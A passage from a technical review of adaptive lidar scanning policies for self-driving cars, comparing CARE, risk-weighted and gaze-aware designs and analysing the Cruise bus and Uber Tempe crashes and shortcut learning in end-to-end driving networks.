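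Average scores can lead engineers to choose the wrong policy. On nuScenes's standard measure, mean average precision, the track-driven policy scored 7.6, 9.7 and 11.0 at the three budgets, and CARE scored 6.8, 9.1 and 11.1. The scores are low partly because the detector handles only five of the ten object types. An engineer choosing by this measure would reject CARE at the two smaller budgets, even though CARE detected over 200 more new objects in their first frame at those budgets.

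Mao and colleagues had found a similar effect in CaTDet when they tested four versions of the small network that searches each full camera image. Average precision stayed between 74.0 and 74.2, while the average delay before the first detection ranged from 3.5 to 4.1 frames. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) extends the criticism beyond new objects. It argues that a detector with a high average score is unusable if it misses the objects that matter for planning.

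### Other ways to spend the budget

Gong and colleagues also compared CARE with policies that spend the reserve differently or ignore tracks altogether. The next table shows the differences from the plain track-driven policy, in percentage points, at budgets of 10%, 20% and 35%. Most published comparisons are with CARE, so the other rows combine two published differences and are approximate.

| Policy | First-sighting recall | Overall recall |
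|---|---|---|
| CARE | +5.2, +5.2, +4.3 | −0.8, −0.5, +0.6 |
| Reserve for every camera detection | About the same as CARE | −0.7, −1.0, −0.1 |
| Reserve for uncertain places | +1.7, +2.5, +2.2 | +0.2, +1.7, +1.1 |
| Rows nearest the horizon only | +3.2, then about the same as CARE | −18.2, −12.0, −5.8 |
| Learned scores for directions | About the same as CARE | −3.2, −1.2, 0.0 |

The second row shows that nearly all of CARE's gain comes from the camera, not from the comparison with the tracks. Ignoring objects that already have tracks helps mainly in crowded scenes. In the third of scenes with the most tracked objects, it raised overall recall by 0.7 points at the 20% budget and by 1.0 point at the 35% budget.

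The uncertainty reserve is based on the same principle as the 2020 light-curtain rule. It measures places where the lidar received returns in the previous frame but the detector found no object. It had the highest overall recall in the study but found fewer new objects than CARE, because a place that has never returned a point doesn't count as uncertain. It still apparently improved on the track-driven policy in both columns without using a camera, so it is a sensible choice for a vehicle whose camera is unreliable.

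A reserve that follows a fixed, even pattern did worse than the plain track-driven policy at every budget. The plain policy also scans without a target, because it uses its leftover budget on random directions. The comparison is therefore between a fixed pattern and a random one. It doesn't show that background scanning is a waste, although Gong and colleagues conclude that a reserve with no particular target does more harm than good.

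The most surprising result came from the horizon policy, which measures a few complete rows around the horizon without using tracks or cameras. It matched CARE on first sightings at the 20% and 35% budgets. Geometry probably explains much of this. For a lidar 1.8 metres above the road, a pedestrian 40 metres away lies between the horizon and 2.6 degrees below it. The whole view runs from 30 degrees below the horizon to 10 degrees above, so most measurements in a random background scan land on nearby road or the air above the traffic. Close objects extend much further below the horizon, and the horizon policy misses many of them.

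Concentrating the background scan near the horizon might recover some of the new objects that track-driven scanning misses. It would require changing only the scan pattern, and it would keep working if the camera failed. Gong and colleagues did not test this approach in combination with tracks.

### Forgetting parked cars at a safe distance

Tracked objects can also take more of the budget than they need. A parked car that the lidar has measured for ten seconds probably needs fewer measurements in the next frame. Gong and colleagues added an optional "forgetting" rule, which gradually shrinks the margin the lidar scans around low-risk objects and moves the saved directions to the reserve.

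The rule applies to objects that are moving away faster than 1 metre a second, or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second. A walking pedestrian is too fast to count as stationary, but one waiting at the kerb does count, just like a parked car. To limit the danger, the rule never applies within a guard distance of the vehicle:

d = k (s₀ + vT)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, s₀ is a standstill gap of 2 metres, T is a following time of 2 seconds and k is a safety factor of 2. The following time comes from the two-second rule taught to drivers. The guard distance is 4 metres when the vehicle is stationary, 22 metres at 16 km/h, the average speed of the nuScenes cars, and 60 metres at 50 km/h. Above about 41 km/h, the guard distance exceeds the test's 50-metre range, so the rule has no effect.

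Gong and colleagues measured the effect on objects within 20 metres, using the same quarter of the scenes as in the delayed-camera test.

| Budget | Guard distance | Change in recall within 20 m | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | −1.8 points | −2.9 to −0.5 |
| 10% | A quarter of the formula | −1.5 points | −2.7 to −0.2 |
| 10% | Full formula | −0.5 points | −1.7 to +0.4 |
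| 20% | Full formula | −3.1 points | −4.7 to −1.5 |

The guard distance prevented most of the loss at the 10% budget but not at 20%, where recall fell by more than it had at 10% with no guard. The guard distance is less than 20 metres whenever the vehicle travels below 14 km/h, so in slow traffic the software could lose track of a pedestrian standing 18 metres away.

Forgetting saves too little to justify that risk. At the 10% budget, forgetting with the full guard released 24 directions per frame, about 1.5% of the budget, and CARE's gain at first sighting doesn't depend on forgetting. Gong and colleagues recommend running CARE without forgetting by default, and suggest forgetting only for the tightest budgets.

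On a real vehicle the savings are smaller still, because the tracker doesn't know exactly where each object is. If σ is the error in an object's position, r its distance and w the width of a column in radians, the software keeps this many columns of margin:

m = σ / (r w), rounded up to a whole number

Gong and colleagues assumed an error of 0.4 metres for their vehicle. With that error, an object closer than about 33 metres keeps at least two columns, the full normal margin, so forgetting saves nothing at that range.

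### A test vehicle with a failed camera

Gong and colleagues also ran the software on a test vehicle with a rotating lidar and one forward camera. During a drive, 104 new objects appeared. CARE detected 17 of them earlier than the track-driven policy, 8 later, and the other 79 at the same time. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would occur about one time in nine, so the drive offers only weak support for CARE.

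In a second session, held in a garage, the camera failed and delivered no images. CARE therefore had no unexplained detections, and it assigned all 37 new objects the same scan directions as the track-driven policy did. Some new groups of lidar points got only one to five scan directions, while those inside areas the system was already covering got 117 to 123. These results show the loop described in the first section occurring on a real vehicle.

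The fallback prevents a camera failure from making CARE worse than ordinary track-driven scanning, but it removes the protection for new objects. Every policy missed several objects that appeared close to the vehicle or at its side. A car that relied on a camera reserve would need to detect a camera failure and respond, for example by slowing down or switching to a denser background scan.

In the garage session, the software's computation took no more than 97.9 milliseconds in 99% of frames, just within the 100-millisecond limit. That figure excludes the time to collect and transfer the sensor data, and the image detector was processing artificial images because the camera had failed. A car with six cameras would probably need a faster computer.

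### The pedestrian behind the parked vehicle

Gong and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test whether earlier detection changes what a car does. In the main scenario, a pedestrian darts out from behind a parked vehicle, and a simple controller brakes once the system detects the pedestrian. They ran each policy five times at the 10% budget.

| | Policies with a camera reserve | Track-driven policy |
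|---|---|---|
| Distance at first detection | About 15 m | 11.9 m |
| Runs in which the car braked | All | 3 of 5 |
| Distance at which it passed the pedestrian | 5.7 m or more | 4.0 m |

None of the 245 runs, in this or any other scenario, ended in a collision. Five runs per policy are too few to estimate how often a car would fail to brake, but the extra three metres would matter on a real street. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 39 km/h can stop within 15 metres, but it would have to be travelling at no more than 34 km/h to stop within 11.9 metres.

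Detection was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. The simulated camera used the pedestrian's true position, and an object counted as detected by the lidar whenever enough points fell on it. CARE still performed best when the researchers made the camera miss up to 40% of objects, and when they delayed its detections by two frames.

Object size also affected the result. When a vehicle cut in front of the car, all the policies detected it about equally well, because even a sparse scan puts enough points on something that large. In a street full of tracked vehicles, with the budget reduced to 3%, CARE detected a crossing pedestrian at 15.1 metres, as early as a full scan did. The policy that reserved measurements for every camera detection didn't detect the pedestrian until 10.3 metres, because it also spread its measurements over the five tracked vehicles. The two policies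 performed equally well at budgets of 5% or more.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 illustrates how much a few metres' delay in detection can matter. A driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child came out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 (27 to under 10 km/h) before the impact. By Waymo's account, late detection was not the problem. But braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour at 6 metres per second squared takes only 4.2 metres. If the car had travelled another 3.1 metres before detecting the child, the difference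 between the two policies in the simulation, it would have hit the child at about 15 miles an hour (24 km/h).

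## Delft: directing the lidar by the cost of missing something

CARE gives a new pedestrian the same priority wherever the car is going. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have tried to account for how much each miss would matter, and published three designs in 2025. The first sets a lidar's power in each direction by the estimated harm of missing something there, the second uses street maps to avoid scanning behind buildings, and the third strengthens the lidar wherever a human driver is not looking. None uses the car's intended manoeuvre, and only the first uses tracks, as one input among several.

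### A map of what a miss would cost

Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues (2025), in *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, divide a square 300 metres across around the car into half-metre cells. Each cell gets a risk score, which estimates the harm that would follow if the lidar missed a target there:

R = S × (w₁L + w₂D + w₃T)

- L depends on the type of lane. It is 1 where pedestrians may be present and 0.552 where only vehicles may be.
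- D covers known objects. The software forecasts several possible paths for each one and multiplies the chance that the object will be in the cell by a cost for its type and orientation. As in Waymo's risk score, harm counts in proportion to its probability.
- T covers the time since the lidar last measured the cell. It is L multiplied by an uncertainty between 0 and 1, which drops to 0 when a lidar point lands in the cell and rises by 0.125 after each scan that puts no point there.
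- S depends on how soon the car could reach the cell.

The software scales D and T so that the largest value of each in the scene is 1, then uses weights of w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 4. The table shows how these weights apply to five places at the same distance, assuming that the largest D comes from a tracked pedestrian.

| Place | L | D | T | Score before S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-only lane, just measured, empty | 0.552 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
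| Crossing, just measured, empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Vehicle-only lane, unmeasured for eight scans | 0.552 | 0 | 0.552 | 2.8 |
| Crossing, just measured, with a tracked pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Crossing, unmeasured for eight scans | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5.0 |

A crossing that the lidar has not measured recently scores higher than one with a known pedestrian on it. A place's priority therefore rises the longer it goes unmeasured, which is the safeguard that GM's ranked regions lacked.

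Some of the score's weights are poorly supported. The value of 0.552 for vehicle-only lanes comes from two pages on an American law firm's website, one giving average settlements for car accidents and the other for pedestrians hit by cars. Settlements depend on insurance and lawyers as well as injuries. The value is also suitable only if pedestrians stay where the map allows them. A person crossing a vehicle-only lane is just as vulnerable as one on a crossing, but until the system is tracking that person, the lane scores little more than half as much as the crossing.

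The factor S has a stranger flaw. If t is the car's travel time to the cell in seconds, then:

S = 0.0667t³ − 0.3t² + 0.0333t + 1 for t up to 3, and 0.5 beyond that

S falls from 1 at the car to 0.8 at one second away, 0.4 at two and 0.2 at three, then jumps to 0.5. The formula comes from *Risk Occupancy* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used it for a different purpose. In that paper, t is the time another road user needs to reach a place, forecasts extend only three seconds ahead, and 0.5 is the value chosen for stationary vehicles. The Delft system gives that value to every cell more than three seconds away.

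For a car at 50 km/h, cells between about 24 and 42 metres away therefore count for less than cells farther off. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that car needs 23 metres to stop, so the cells that count for less are at distances where detecting a child would still leave just enough room. The effect is diluted because the lidar sets one power level for a whole sector, and a sector contains cells at every distance. Travel time also doesn't depend on direction, so a cell 20 metres behind a moving car gets the same S as one 20 metres ahead.

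### Moving range from one direction to another

The lidar's view consists of N equal sectors, eight in the tests. If Pᵢ is the laser power in sector i, the software has to respect two limits:

(1/N) Σ Pᵢ = P_avg and Pᵢ ≤ P_max

The first limit fixes the average power, and the second is a cap meant to protect people's eyes. Within those limits, the software chooses the powers that minimise the sum of (1 − p) × R over all cells, where p is the lidar's chance of detecting a target in the cell.

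Suppose the average stays at 6 watts per sector when the software doubles the power in two of the eight sectors. Those two get 12 watts each, the cap Hogendoorn and colleagues used. That leaves 24 watts for the other six, or 4 watts each. If range grows with the square root of power, it rises by 41% in the two favoured sectors and falls by 18% in the other six. The table assumes that an even scan reaches 100 metres and that the car is standing at a junction.

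| | Even scan | Two favoured sectors | Other six sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 6 W | 12 W | 4 W |
| Range | 100 m | 141 m | 82 m |
| Warning of a vehicle approaching at 15 m/s | 6.7 s | 9.4 s | 5.4 s |

The square-root assumption agrees with the paper's detection model, which Hogendoorn and colleagues took from *Comparison of SPAD, SiPM and APD performance for ToF LiDAR application* by Nagai, Barry and colleagues. In that model, the chance of detection depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which for this type of detector is proportional to the laser power that returns. *Analytical Evaluation of Signal to Noise Ratios for SiPM and APD* (2023), a technical note from onsemi, the chip maker where Nagai and colleagues work, gives the returned power as proportional to P/d², where d is the distance. To keep the same chance of detection, d therefore has to change in proportion to the square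 root of P.

Steering the lidar therefore doesn't change the total area it covers. The area a sector covers is proportional to the square of its range, and so to its power. Since the total power is fixed, any area gained in one direction is lost in another.

The P/d² rule holds only for targets larger than the laser spot, and it ignores light lost in the air. A target smaller than the spot also catches a smaller share of the light as it gets farther away, so the return falls with the fourth power of distance. Doubling the power then adds only 19% to the range, and cutting the power by a third shortens the range by 10%. Fog also reduces the range gained from extra power.

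Hogendoorn and colleagues simulated the system on 280 moments from seven nuScenes scenes. Compared with an even scan of the same average power, it cut the total remaining risk by a median of about 42% at 6 watts and 50% at 9 watts. At 12 watts it made no difference, because every sector was already at the cap. (The cap comes from a Velodyne data sheet, and 12 watts is also about what the whole nuScenes lidar consumes, motor included, so the watts are best read as relative levels.)

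These percentages measure the same quantity that the software minimises. If the score undervalues a person crossing a vehicle-only lane, directing lidar power away from that person counts as an improvement. Hogendoorn and colleagues conclude that their design improves detection in the driving lane and at intersections, but they don't report recall for real objects or for first sightings.

The limits also set no minimum power for each sector. At an average of 6 watts, the software could put 12 watts into four sectors and nothing into the other four. The time-since-measured term would then raise the risk in the unpowered sectors, and the software would direct power back to them. In the simulations, where scans were half a second apart, the uncertainty took four seconds to reach its maximum, long enough for a car at 15 metres a second to travel 60 metres. At ten scans a second, it would take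 0.8 seconds with the same settings. A minimum power would guarantee every sector a background scan whatever the weights were.

Another weakness is that the software may keep sending power towards places the lidar cannot reach. A side street behind a building, for example, stays unmeasured, so its uncertainty stays at the maximum. The formula for the chance of detection includes only distance and power, so it doesn't account for the building blocking the light.

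### ELLAS: not scanning behind walls

*ELLAS* (Rhemrev, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) describes a spinning lidar that uses a map of fixed obstacles to set how far it measures in each direction and how fast it turns. If a wall stands 10 metres away, the lidar doesn't need to wait for echoes from 50 metres. It can also turn faster past the wall, because its measurements land closer together on nearby surfaces. It uses the time it saves to measure in the open directions.

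The method again divides the circle into eight sectors. For each one, the software finds the distance dᵢ to the farthest visible obstacle on the map. It then chooses the ranges rᵢ and the scanning times Tᵢ that make the sum of the ranges as large as possible, subject to three main conditions:

- rᵢ must not exceed dᵢ.
- The scanning times must add up to the time for one turn.
- Each Tᵢ must be long enough for the chosen range and for the motor's top speed.

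Rhemrev and colleagues built a prototype from a hobby-grade sensor with a maximum range of 4 metres. To place measurements 20 centimetres apart at a range of r metres, it needs this many seconds per sector:

T ≥ 0.26r² + 0.08r + 0.03

At one turn every four seconds, an even scan spends half a second on each sector and reaches 1.2 metres. If six sectors face walls half a metre away, they need only 0.14 seconds each, but the motor can't turn that fast, so they take 0.18. The two open sectors can share the remaining 2.9 seconds, which extends their range to 2.2 metres. Unlike the risk map, ELLAS gains this range mostly by giving up range behind the walls, where no lidar could have measured anything. The sectors facing walls lose some density, but their measurements are still at most 20 centimetres apart.

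The test used a floor two metres square, with two model buildings and a miniature pedestrian who was not on the map. ELLAS obtained several points on the pedestrian, and the even scan none. The pedestrian stood 1.2 metres ahead, exactly at the even scan's calculated limit, so a small difference in range was enough to decide the result. In simulations at about 40,000 positions in the same layout, ELLAS always covered at least as much of the open space as an even scan. The gain was largest close to the walls. There was no gain when the lidar turned very slowly, because an even scan then had time to measure everything, or when the lidar turned too fast to measure as far as the walls in any sector.

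The prototype took about a minute to acquire one scan, mostly because it had to communicate with a separate computer. Rhemrev and colleagues suggest calculating the settings for every location in advance, so that a car could load them as it drives. The settings would then depend on where the car is and which way it faces, but not on what it is about to do.

ELLAS fails when something on the map no longer blocks the view. For example, a developer might knock down a wall 15 metres to the right of a junction to make a driveway. If the map still contains the wall, the lidar measures only 15 metres in that direction. The car then gets 1.5 seconds of warning of a van coming down the driveway at 10 metres a second, instead of the six it would get from an even scan with a range of 60 metres. The opposite error, a new building missing from the map, only wastes scanning time. A gap elsewhere in the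 same sector protects the car, because the farthest obstacle sets how far the lidar measures.

The car could detect this kind of error by having the lidar measure slightly past the mapped wall. If no echo came back from the wall, it would probably be gone, and the software could restore the full range in that sector. Rhemrev and colleagues do not include such a check. They do discuss errors in the car's estimate of its position and direction, which could also lead it to apply a wall's short range to an open street. For these, they suggest choosing settings that work across the likely errors.

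Even an accurate map can mislead the system, because it records whether each spot is occupied but not how tall the obstacle is. Rhemrev and colleagues list guard rails among the obstacles a map could supply. A deer standing behind a guard rail is visible over it, but a lidar that stopped measuring at the rail might miss the deer until it jumped over. A three-dimensional version would need data on what each obstacle hides, as well as where it is.

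### Scanning where the driver is not looking

The third design, from *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Scarì, Myers and colleagues, 2025), is for cars with a human driver and an assistance system that gives warnings. It tracks the driver's eyes and treats the 60 degrees around their gaze as the region the driver is watching. The lidar uses less power or turns faster there, and concentrates on the remaining 300 degrees.

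This is the reverse of GM's patent, which suggested ranking regions by how much attention a human driver would give them. If a driver watching for traffic on the left overlooks a pedestrian on the right, a sensor that copied the driver would probably miss the pedestrian too, but the Delft lidar would focus more on the right. But it would give weaker backup on the left, where it relies on the driver to notice what is there.

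The power rule resembles the one for the risk map. If P is the average power, then:

(60 × P_low + 300 × P_high) / 360 = P

Halving the lidar's power in the 60 degrees the driver is watching raises the power elsewhere by only 10%. If range scales with the square root of power, the lidar loses 29% of its range where the driver is looking and gains 5% everywhere else. Even switching the laser off in the driver's region would add only 10% to the range outside it. The gain is small because the freed power is spread over the other 300 degrees. It would be larger if the power went only to the directions that matter, such as the other arm of a junction, but that would require information about the planned manoeuvre.

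Scarì and colleagues tested the idea in the CARLA simulator. A car stood at a T-junction while other vehicles approached from both sides at 50 km/h. No human took part, and the simulated gaze stayed fixed to the left. The vehicle on the right counted as detected once the lidar received a single point at the expected height.

| Fog | Ordinary lidar | Lidar with more power away from the gaze |
|---|---|---|
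| None | About 5.8 s before arrival | About the same |
| 25% | About 4.5 s | Close to the result without fog |
| 50% | About 3.5 s | About 1 s earlier |

Changing only the turning speed produced denser points away from the gaze but no earlier detection.

The gain in fog is larger than the power rule seems to allow. At 50 km/h, detecting the vehicle 4.5 seconds before arrival rather than 3.5 means detecting it from about 63 metres away rather than 49. That would take about 65% more power in clear air, and more still in fog, but the rule can add at most 20%. Scarì and colleagues do not explain how the simulation converted power into range. The test shows that extra range helps in fog, but a real lidar with a fixed power supply may not achieve the full one-second gain.

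A prototype lidar system on the roof of a car used a webcam to track the driver's eyes. While the driver looked about 60 degrees to the left, the system recorded dense points on two pedestrians and a cyclist (Scarì, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Demo*). It completed one scan every seven seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 100 metres, so the demonstration shows only that the parts work together.

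### When looking is not noticing

The scheme assumes that drivers notice what they look at. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) point out in their review, *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, that people detect most objects in a scene with peripheral vision, and that looking straight at an object does not guarantee that the brain processes it.

Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, in *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, measured how well drivers' gaze predicts what they notice. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality simulator and pressed a button whenever they noticed a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. A simple rule, that drivers are aware of whatever their gaze has touched in the last ten seconds, was right 47% of the time. Always guessing "unaware" was right 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on gaze and the layout of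 the scene reached 72%. The simple rule classed 46% of the unnoticed objects as noticed, and drivers had noticed 59% of the objects it classed as unnoticed.

Those figures concern gaze on individual objects, but the Delft lidar uses a much wider region. The wider region accounts for peripheral vision, but the lidar may then reduce its power on a pedestrian 30 degrees from where the driver is looking. If the driver overlooks that pedestrian, the system is worse than an ordinary lidar where the driver needs help.

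Drivers can forget a vehicle they have looked at, but this is probably less of a problem for the Delft lidar because it responds to where they are looking now. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, stopped a simulator just as drivers pulled out at a junction and asked them which vehicles were approaching. In the last of their three experiments, 16 of 45 drivers failed to report a motorcycle, and 11 of the 16 had looked directly at it. On average, those 11 had last looked at it 2.2 seconds before pulling out, compared with 1.0 second on the occasions when they remembered a motorcycle. After that last look, they had turned their heads to check elsewhere, so the lidar would probably have returned to full power on the motorcycle's side before they pulled out. A system that treated everything the driver had recently looked at as known would have kept the power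 reduced there.

The design is weakest when the driver is looking at the danger without taking it in. Scarì and colleagues give mind wandering and fog as examples, and suggest reducing the difference in power between the two regions in such conditions. But fog was the only condition in which their lidar gave an earlier warning. Evening out the power would protect the region the driver is looking at but lose part of that benefit.

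They also warn that drivers may come to trust the system and look around less. A driver who relies on the lidar to cover the right-hand side of a junction would skip a glance that might have caught the approaching car. In the clear-weather test, the directed lidar detected that car no earlier than an ordinary lidar did.

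## Two crashes and a network test: when expectation outweighs measurement

Software can measure an object but plan around what it predicted the object would do, just as a driver can look at a motorcycle and then forget it. This happened in two well-documented crashes of self-driving cars, and tests of driving networks have found a related weakness.

There seems to be no public account of a crash caused by planner-controlled sensing. Few cars have had sensors that turn, and recall notices describe faults briefly, so such a crash could be recorded under another description. Cruise's cars had turning sensors, but its software recalls after the bus crash and the October 2023 collision concerned other faults. The later recall covered 950 units, according to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2023). NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's driver assistance, but that case concerns failures in low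 visibility (Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*).

In the self-confirming loop of track-driven scanning, the system misses an object because it takes too few measurements of it, but in both crashes the sensors were measuring the object that the car hit. The cases below are therefore evidence about the internal map and the forecasts made from it, not about steered sensors.

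### The bus that seemed to keep moving

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Such a bus has two sections with a flexible joint between them. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives the sequence:

1. The bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car, and the car detected both sections.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one.
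3. The bus slowed down, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it.
4. The car started braking too late to avoid the bus.

The impact speed was about 10 miles an hour (16 km/h). In its public explanation, Cruise wrote that the car had reacted to its prediction of how the front section, which it could no longer see, would move, rather than to the rear section's actual movement.

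A tracker normally corrects each forecast with the next measurement. If f is the forecast position, m the measured one and K a weight between 0 and 1, a common form of the correction is:

x = f + K (m − f)

A hidden object provides no measurement m, so the estimate x is just the forecast, and any error in it can grow. Suppose the bus was moving at 5 metres a second and braked at 2 metres per second squared. After two seconds, a forecast that assumed a steady speed would put the front section 4 metres too far ahead. Because the bus's length is fixed, the software could have used the measured position of the rear section to correct its estimate of the front. Instead, it used the estimate of the front to predict the rear.

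More measurements would probably not have helped. The car's sensors could already detect the rear section, and none of them could have detected the front section through it. Even with the false forecast, a track-driven lidar would have pointed the right way, because the bus was still in the same direction, only closer. But a light curtain placed at the forecast distance would have failed, because the back of the bus would have blocked the laser before it got there.

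The car needed only a little more warning to avoid the collision. A car travelling at 10 miles an hour stops in 1.7 metres when braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the bus had already stopped and the car had been travelling at 8 metres a second before it braked, braking about 0.2 seconds earlier would have been enough.

Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January. It installed a fix on 25 March, two days after the crash, and filed a recall covering 300 vehicles on 3 April. Its cars had driven more than a million miles without a human driver and had no other collision from this cause. Cruise concluded that the update would prevent the same failure from happening again, but did not explain what the update changed. The software may now give more weight to the visible section, or it may only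 handle this type of bus differently.

### The pedestrian who kept becoming a new object

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a lidar, a set of eight radars and a set of cameras, each covering the full circle around the car. It does not mention the sensors being steered by the car's plan or by its object tracks.

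Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and usually assigned it a goal based on that class. For example, the software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to forecast a path.

This was fragile because the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed, and it treated any "other" object as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still forecast a crossing from the person's measured speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

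| Time before impact | Class | Earlier positions used | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (first radar detection) | None yet | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (first lidar detection) | No | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | No | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Yes | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Dropped at each change | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
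| 2.6 s | Bicycle | No | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Yes | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | No | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | No | In the car's lane |

The measurements contained enough information for a much better forecast. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person moves 1.8 metres in the 1.3 seconds between the first lidar detection and the first forecast of movement. Lidar measures position to within a few centimetres, so the direction of movement would have been clear. If the software had projected that movement forward from 2.5 seconds before impact, it would have placed her 3.5 metres farther across the road, about the width of a lane, when the car arrived.

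The loss of earlier positions explains only part of the failure. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept the same classification and used earlier positions, but it still forecast a bicycle travelling along the left lane. At walking pace, she would have moved 1.4 metres sideways in that second. The software evidently gave more weight to the goal it had assigned to a bicycle than to the movement it had measured.

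Expectation therefore outweighed measurement when the software used an object's class to predict its path. That prediction relied on the designers' assumption about where people cross. Uber's operators had reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from crosswalks, and their training covered such pedestrians, but the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

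The original sensor data could have been enough with different software, although denser measurements might have helped the software settle on a class. Uber later reran the data from the crash through software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber's own engineers produced this result already knowing what had gone wrong, and the software included other changes, so the test does not isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions.

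A forecast can be accurate enough to aim a sensor but far too inaccurate to plan a path. If a track-driven lidar had been aimed as if the woman were stationary, it would have been off by only 14 centimetres after a tenth of a second, and its next dense scan would still have covered her. Over the 2.5 seconds relevant to planning, the same assumption was wrong by 3.5 metres.

### Braking as if the alarm were false

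The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it expected false alarms, and it relied on the operator to respond to real emergencies. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits. The system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was still travelling at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

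The delay did less harm than the late forecast. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when it recognised the emergency. Braking immediately at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles an hour. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second, so the car would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour even without the delay.

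The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

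Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three. Since the crash, Uber has kept the factory system on during tests and removed the one-second delay.

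### How a network learns to drive by inertia

An end-to-end network can learn expectations from its training data, even though it has no written rule that a bicycle follows its lane. One of the strongest expectations is that the car will keep doing what it is already doing.

Researchers call the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn its "ego status". In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on ego status and a simple driving command, with no camera images. On the nuScenes dataset, its planned positions over the next three seconds differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.35 metres. The average for VAD, a well-known driving network that also used cameras, was 0.37 metres. The network without cameras did so well partly because 73.9% of the data is straight driving, where keeping the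 same speed and direction is usually right.

They then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. Its perception failed completely, but its planned paths got only slightly worse. Changing the speed supplied to the network affected the paths much more.

Training can produce this because a rare mistake can add little to the average error. A car at 10 metres a second travels 30 metres in three seconds if its speed stays constant, but only 21 metres if the human driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared for a pedestrian. A network that ignores the pedestrian is wrong by 9 metres, but if this happens in one example out of 100, it adds only 9 centimetres to the average error. Small improvements in ordinary driving can therefore reduce the average error more than learning to notice the pedestrian would.

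The average also does not show where the planned path leads. The network without cameras planned paths that hit the edge of the road 2.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% for UniAD, which used both cameras and ego status.

### Separating the scene from the car's motion

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortcut to the network's design as well as its data. VAD turns camera images into an overhead map of features, but it adds the car's motion while building that map, so the planner receives a mixture of what the cameras recorded and how the car was already moving. Tang and colleagues say the car then drives "by inertia" when it should be driving by sight.

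Their network, AdaptiveAD, has two branches:

- The scene-driven branch builds its overhead map without ego status, detects objects and road features, and proposes a path.
- The ego-driven branch includes ego status and proposes a path without a separate step for detecting objects.

A final module starts from a summary of the scene-driven map and combines the two proposals. It can give more weight to the scene in a turn or near an obstacle, and more to the car's motion on an empty straight road.

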